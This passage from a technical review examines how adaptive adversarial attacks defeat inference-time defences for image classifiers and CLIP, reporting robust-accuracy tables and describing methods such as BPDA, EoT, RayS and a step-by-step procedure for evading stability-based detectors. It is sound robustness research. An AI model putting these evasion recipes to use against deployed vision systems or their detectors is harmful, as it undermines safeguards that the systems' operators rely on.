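| Pang and colleagues' adaptive attack | about 57% |
| PGD through the blending | 43.9% |
| *Static model without the defence* | *42.5%* |

Mixup inference seemed to add 21 points of accuracy, but about one remained, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a longer attack could probably lower accuracy further.

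### Clean images among the attacked ones

The default behaviour of AutoAttack, a widely used software package, also inflated many results. It returns the original image when its attack fails or when the model already misclassifies that image. This doesn't affect the score when researchers test a static model, because a failed attack counts as a correct answer either way. But if they save the images and feed them to a defended model, most of the "attacked" images for a fairly robust network are clean.

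A defence that moves images can correct some wrong predictions and spoil some right ones. It is most likely to spoil predictions on images that the attacker has pushed close to the decision boundary but not across it, and AutoAttack replaces those images with the clean originals. The test therefore includes most of the corrections and few of the losses. AutoAttack also does not push an image further once its label has changed, which makes its successes easier to undo.

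Croce and colleagues measured the effect by transferring the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not they had changed the static model's label. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The third defence adds a layer whose output is meant to settle into a stable state.

| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack's output, transferred | Highest-loss perturbations, transferred | Strongest attack |
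|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Reverse attack of Mao and colleagues | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| Stable-state layer | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |

(For the 69.2%, the appendix names a larger network than the one in the rest of the row. This is probably a slip, since it compares the figure directly with the 65.9%, and Wu and colleagues report 70.07% for the smaller network.)

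Each defence seems to gain six to eight points on AutoAttack's output. Transferring the unsuccessful perturbations as well removes about half of the gain for the first two defences and all of it for the third. The same flaw in the test may account for part of the gains that Hedge Defense and the reverse attack had under AutoAttack on the TRADES network, which would help explain why those gains were so similar. It would also fit with Wu and colleagues' results, where PGD often looked stronger than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is much stronger on static models.

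### Nine defences under attack

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that run an iterative computation at inference time. Their attacker knows the defence and all the networks it uses, but can't predict its random numbers. The table compares the robust accuracy that each defence's designers reported with what Croce and colleagues measured. The time column shows how much longer a prediction takes than with the static model alone.

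| Defence | Time | Reported | Measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Reverse attack of Mao and colleagues | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Stable-state layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Steps toward what a detector considers clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Denoising with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
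| One step guided by a second network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Correcting the network's activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Making altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

(The defence that corrects activations faced a budget of only 2/255. Its designers had reported 50%, and the 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the original test.)

The first five defences run on adversarially trained networks, and none improved on its static model. The other four run on networks with little or no robustness of their own. These four added some robustness, but only the generative model added much, and its 33.7% is still far below what adversarial training achieves without any extra time per prediction.

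**Hedge Defense.** Croce and colleagues wrote their own version because the official code wasn't available. They attacked it with APGD, aiming at five wrong labels in turn for 50 steps each, and combined BPDA with an average over four random draws. To save time, they shortened the defence from 20 steps to 5 while computing the perturbations, then tested the results on the full defence. They used three adversarially trained networks: one from Sven Gowal's team, one from Yair Carmon's, and a smaller one from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. These are the robust accuracies in per cent:

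| Network | Static model | Hedge Defense, transferred attack | Hedge Defense, adaptive attack | Hedge Defense, worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| Carmon | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

The defence gains 3 to 9 points under transferred attacks. When the attacker can choose either attack for each image, the defence scores within a quarter of a point of the static model on two networks and two points below it on the third. The test covered only 1,000 images, so the results across the three networks are stronger evidence that the gain disappears than that the defence does harm.

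The anti-adversary layer raises the classifier's confidence without moving the decision boundary, so Croce and colleagues argue that any measured gain must come from making attacks harder to compute. High confidence everywhere flattens the loss, which causes numerical trouble for PGD and for black-box attacks that use the model's scores. They therefore used RayS, which needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced the accuracy of both the defended and the static model to 66.6%. Perturbations transferred from the static model reduced both further, to 63.7%.

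Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, and measured 86.0% accuracy both with and without the layer. The network scores 88.0% on clean images, so the attacks had hardly worked. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's team used them incorrectly or stopped them too early.

Mao and colleagues' defence, the reverse attack, compares each image with others. Their code takes those others from the same batch of attacked images, so an attacker who controls the batch can tamper with the comparison. To check whether this gave the attacker an unfair advantage, Croce and colleagues built a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden. This version didn't improve on the static model, even under transferred attacks. Fixing the random numbers in the original setup lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%, so the randomness helped a little. To save computing time, they used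 batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have weakened the defence.

No single attack was best for all nine defences. RayS worked best against the anti-adversary layer, a transferred attack against the stable-state layer, and versions of APGD against the rest. For the defence that makes altered copies agree, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, not just the last, to steer every stage toward a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues infer from cases like these that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, for example, fell short on two of the four defences that both it and their team had attacked. In 2020 they concluded that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand, but they had fixed programs like AutoAttack in mind, and wrote years before AI agents could read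 a defence's code and write an attack for it.

### Why Wu and colleagues found a gain

Wu and colleagues tested Hedge Defense against an attacker who knew about it, using Carmon's network, one of the three that Croce and colleagues used. At each PGD step, they ran the full defence, computed the gradient at the altered image and used it to update the attacked one, which is BPDA with the identity. Accuracy fell only from 66.38% to 65.78%, compared with 63.17% for the static model under ordinary PGD, and they concluded that most of the gain was real.

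Unlike the later attack, theirs used one random draw per step instead of an average, and it raised the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead of aiming at particular wrong labels. Their own results also suggest it was weak. Taken together, the nine transferred attacks in the same paper had already reduced the defended network's accuracy to 63.10%. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use attacks that ignore it, so 65.78% can't be the network's accuracy against a well-informed attacker.

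Researchers also disagree about what makes a test fair. Wu and colleagues hold that a defence should never interfere with the attacker's computation, so they left the defence out when computing the perturbations for their main results. They regard this as a favour to the attacker, because adding a single defensive step after each attack step weakened the attack so much that accuracy rose above 80%. Croce and colleagues consider leaving the defence out to be the central flaw. The 80% result shows that including the defence carelessly is worse for the attacker than ignoring it, but a real attacker would try another way of including it.

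Wu and colleagues also checked for the standard signs that a defence merely hides its gradients. One such sign is that a one-step attack works better than a many-step one. This sign was absent for the TRADES network with Hedge Defense, where accuracy was 68.21% under the one-step attack FGSM and 58.99% under the many-step attack PGD. But the PGD perturbations were computed on the static model, so the result is good evidence that the static model has usable gradients, which nobody doubted, and little evidence about the gradients of the defended system.

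Wu and colleagues' best argument is that an attacker needs a whole region of wrong predictions to beat a defence that moves the image, and that such a region should be harder to find than a single wrong point. This is true, and it is why attackers average over random draws. But such regions seem to be common, since random noise undid almost none of PGD's damage in the paper's own tests.

### Attackers can choose how stable the input is

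The previous section's question was whether attacked inputs are fragile or unusually stable. Tramèr and colleagues point out that common attacks leave images either abnormally close to the decision boundary or with abnormally high confidence. An attacker who knows that the defender is measuring stability can aim for the range between these extremes, where clean images are.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detector of Roth and colleagues, which adds noise to an image and checks whether the scores of other labels rise unusually. Roth and colleagues had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For each picture they attacked, Tramèr and colleagues took a clean picture from another class and used PGD to make the logits of the first match those of the second. An attacked picture of a frog then gets the scores of an ordinary picture of a ship, with no excess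 confidence. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues' method for restoring the correct label relies on the same unusual rises in score, so it should also work poorly against an attack that hides them.

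The detector of Yu and colleagues seems harder to evade because its two tests pull in opposite directions: the noise test favours images deep inside a region, and the step count favours images near the boundary. The designers had tried an attack with a loss made of four terms, which is difficult to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler one:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get an attacked image with high confidence in a wrong label.
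2. Consider the straight line between this image and the clean original, and test the midpoint.
3. If the midpoint withstands noise but is too far from the boundary, move toward the original. If it is close to the boundary but too sensitive to noise, move back toward the attacked image.
4. Halve the interval and repeat until the image passes both tests. If an image fails both, start again with a new PGD run.

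This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

CLIP defences that decide whether to act by measuring how far noise moves an embedding have the same kind of weakness. An attacker could try to evade the rule of Xing and colleagues by raising the ratio $\tau$ above their threshold of 0.2 while keeping the label wrong. If that worked, the counterattack would never start, and the attacker would have only random noise to overcome. To evade the strong-noise rule of Malik and colleagues, the attacker would instead have to keep the embedding's movement small, which may be harder if that movement reflects how far the attack has displaced the image.

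### The CLIP counterattacks

Xing and colleagues, whose main tests assume an attacker unaware of the defence, say openly that adaptive attacks can circumvent defences of this kind. They cite Croce and colleagues, and write down what such an attack on their own method would look like. If $\varphi(x)$ is the image after the counterattack, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(\varphi(x')), y)$$

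which is the attack on $F$ from the start of this section in different notation. BPDA applies directly, since the counterattack changes each colour value by at most 4/255, and EoT can deal with the random noise from which it starts.

The counterattack has trouble even with attackers who know nothing about it. Kim and Um tested it on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They compared a very weak attack, one PGD step with a budget of 1/255, with a strong one of 100 steps with a budget of 4/255:

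| Attack | Original counterattack | Two-view counterattack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Weak | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Strong | 26.3% | 80.6% |

The two-view version loses almost no accuracy as the attack gets stronger. This is an improvement against transferred attacks, but the record of Hedge Defense and the reverse attack shows that such results are a poor guide to performance against adaptive attacks. The new version also helps an attacker because its smooth weighting is easier to differentiate than the original's abrupt yes-or-no decision, though the attacker would need expectation over transformation (EoT) to handle the random views.

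### Attackers who cannot adapt

A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker may still be useful against attackers who know less. Tramèr and colleagues see little value in this, because they consider it easy to defend against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They would move tests against such an attacker to an appendix, as a check that the simplest attacks fail.

Keeping the defence secret doesn't protect it from every attacker. Anyone who can send images to the deployed system and see its answers can attack $F$ without knowing that $\eta$ exists. RayS reduced the benefit of the anti-adversary layer to zero without using any knowledge of the layer. Alfarra and colleagues showed that the layer slows down black-box attacks that rely on scores, so it has some value in a service that reveals scores and faces such attacks. But a service could withhold those scores by returning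 only labels, without needing the layer.

A defence can still help against attackers who compute a perturbation on a copy of the static model and get few chances to test it on the real system. This could plausibly happen with CLIP, since anyone can download its weights and a company might add an unannounced defence. Hedge Defense's gains of 3 to 9 points under properly transferred attacks are a fair estimate of what a defence can offer in this situation on an adversarially trained network. The gains last only until the attacker guesses that the defence is there, and publishing a method makes it easier to guess.

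These gains also require more computation. Hedge Defense needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes through the network for each image, attacked or not. Wu and colleagues reply that the attacker has to do as much computation, and that a few steps give most of the benefit. Croce and colleagues suggest that the defender's extra computation could be a strength if it forced even more on the attacker. So far the balance has favoured the attacker. Croce and colleagues' attack on Hedge Defense takes about 6,000 backward passes per image, 24 times as many as the same attack on the static model, but the defender's predictions take 46 times as long. The attacker did better by using a shortened copy of the defence, and needs to do the computation only for images that are worth attacking.

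Croce and colleagues still call inference-time defences a promising line of research, and stress that nine failures don't rule out the whole idea. A system $F$ that can change its input or its own parameters has more freedom than a static model $f$, and nothing mathematically prevents $F$ from being more robust. The generative denoiser, which raised a network's robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, shows that an improvement can survive an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues ask designers to transfer unsuccessful perturbations as well as successful ones, to try both score-based and label-only black-box attacks, and to attack the complete defence, using BPDA and EoT where necessary. If an adaptive attack is weaker than one that ignores the defence, they take this as a sign that the adaptive attack is flawed.

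### What a test of Zhang and Xu's method would involve

Zhang and Xu's method was not among the nine, but it should be one of the easier defences to attack. It takes a single step, so there is no long chain of computations to approximate, and BPDA with the identity is exact except where a sign changes. Only the choice of labels is random. If the defender draws nine different labels on CIFAR-10, there are ten possible draws, one for each label left out, and the attacker can average over all of them. On CIFAR-100 there are nearly two trillion, so the attacker would have to sample from them.

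The computation is manageable too. Each run of the defence takes nine backward passes, and the attacker needs one more for the gradient at the altered image. With 250 attack steps and four draws per step, as in the attack on Hedge Defense, the total is 10,000 backward passes per image, less than twice as many as Croce and colleagues used.

The method's best results come from combining it with cropping, with resizing and padding, or with mixup inference, and other researchers have broken each of these three defences on its own. That doesn't prove the combinations would fail, but it removes one reason to expect them to hold. On the network with interpolated adversarial training, for example, the gradient steps added about 5 points to mixup inference under the 200-step untargeted attack, bringing accuracy to 68.8%. To keep that accuracy against an attack like Tramèr and colleagues', the gradient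 steps would have to add about 25 points.

The mixup models could lose more robustness, because they have almost none without the defence. In Croce and colleagues' tests, three of the four defences on networks like these ended with accuracy under attack below 13%. The exception used a separately trained generative model, which gave it information about clean images that the classifier's own gradients may not contain. Zhang and Xu's steps use only those gradients, and an attacker who has the network can compute all of them.
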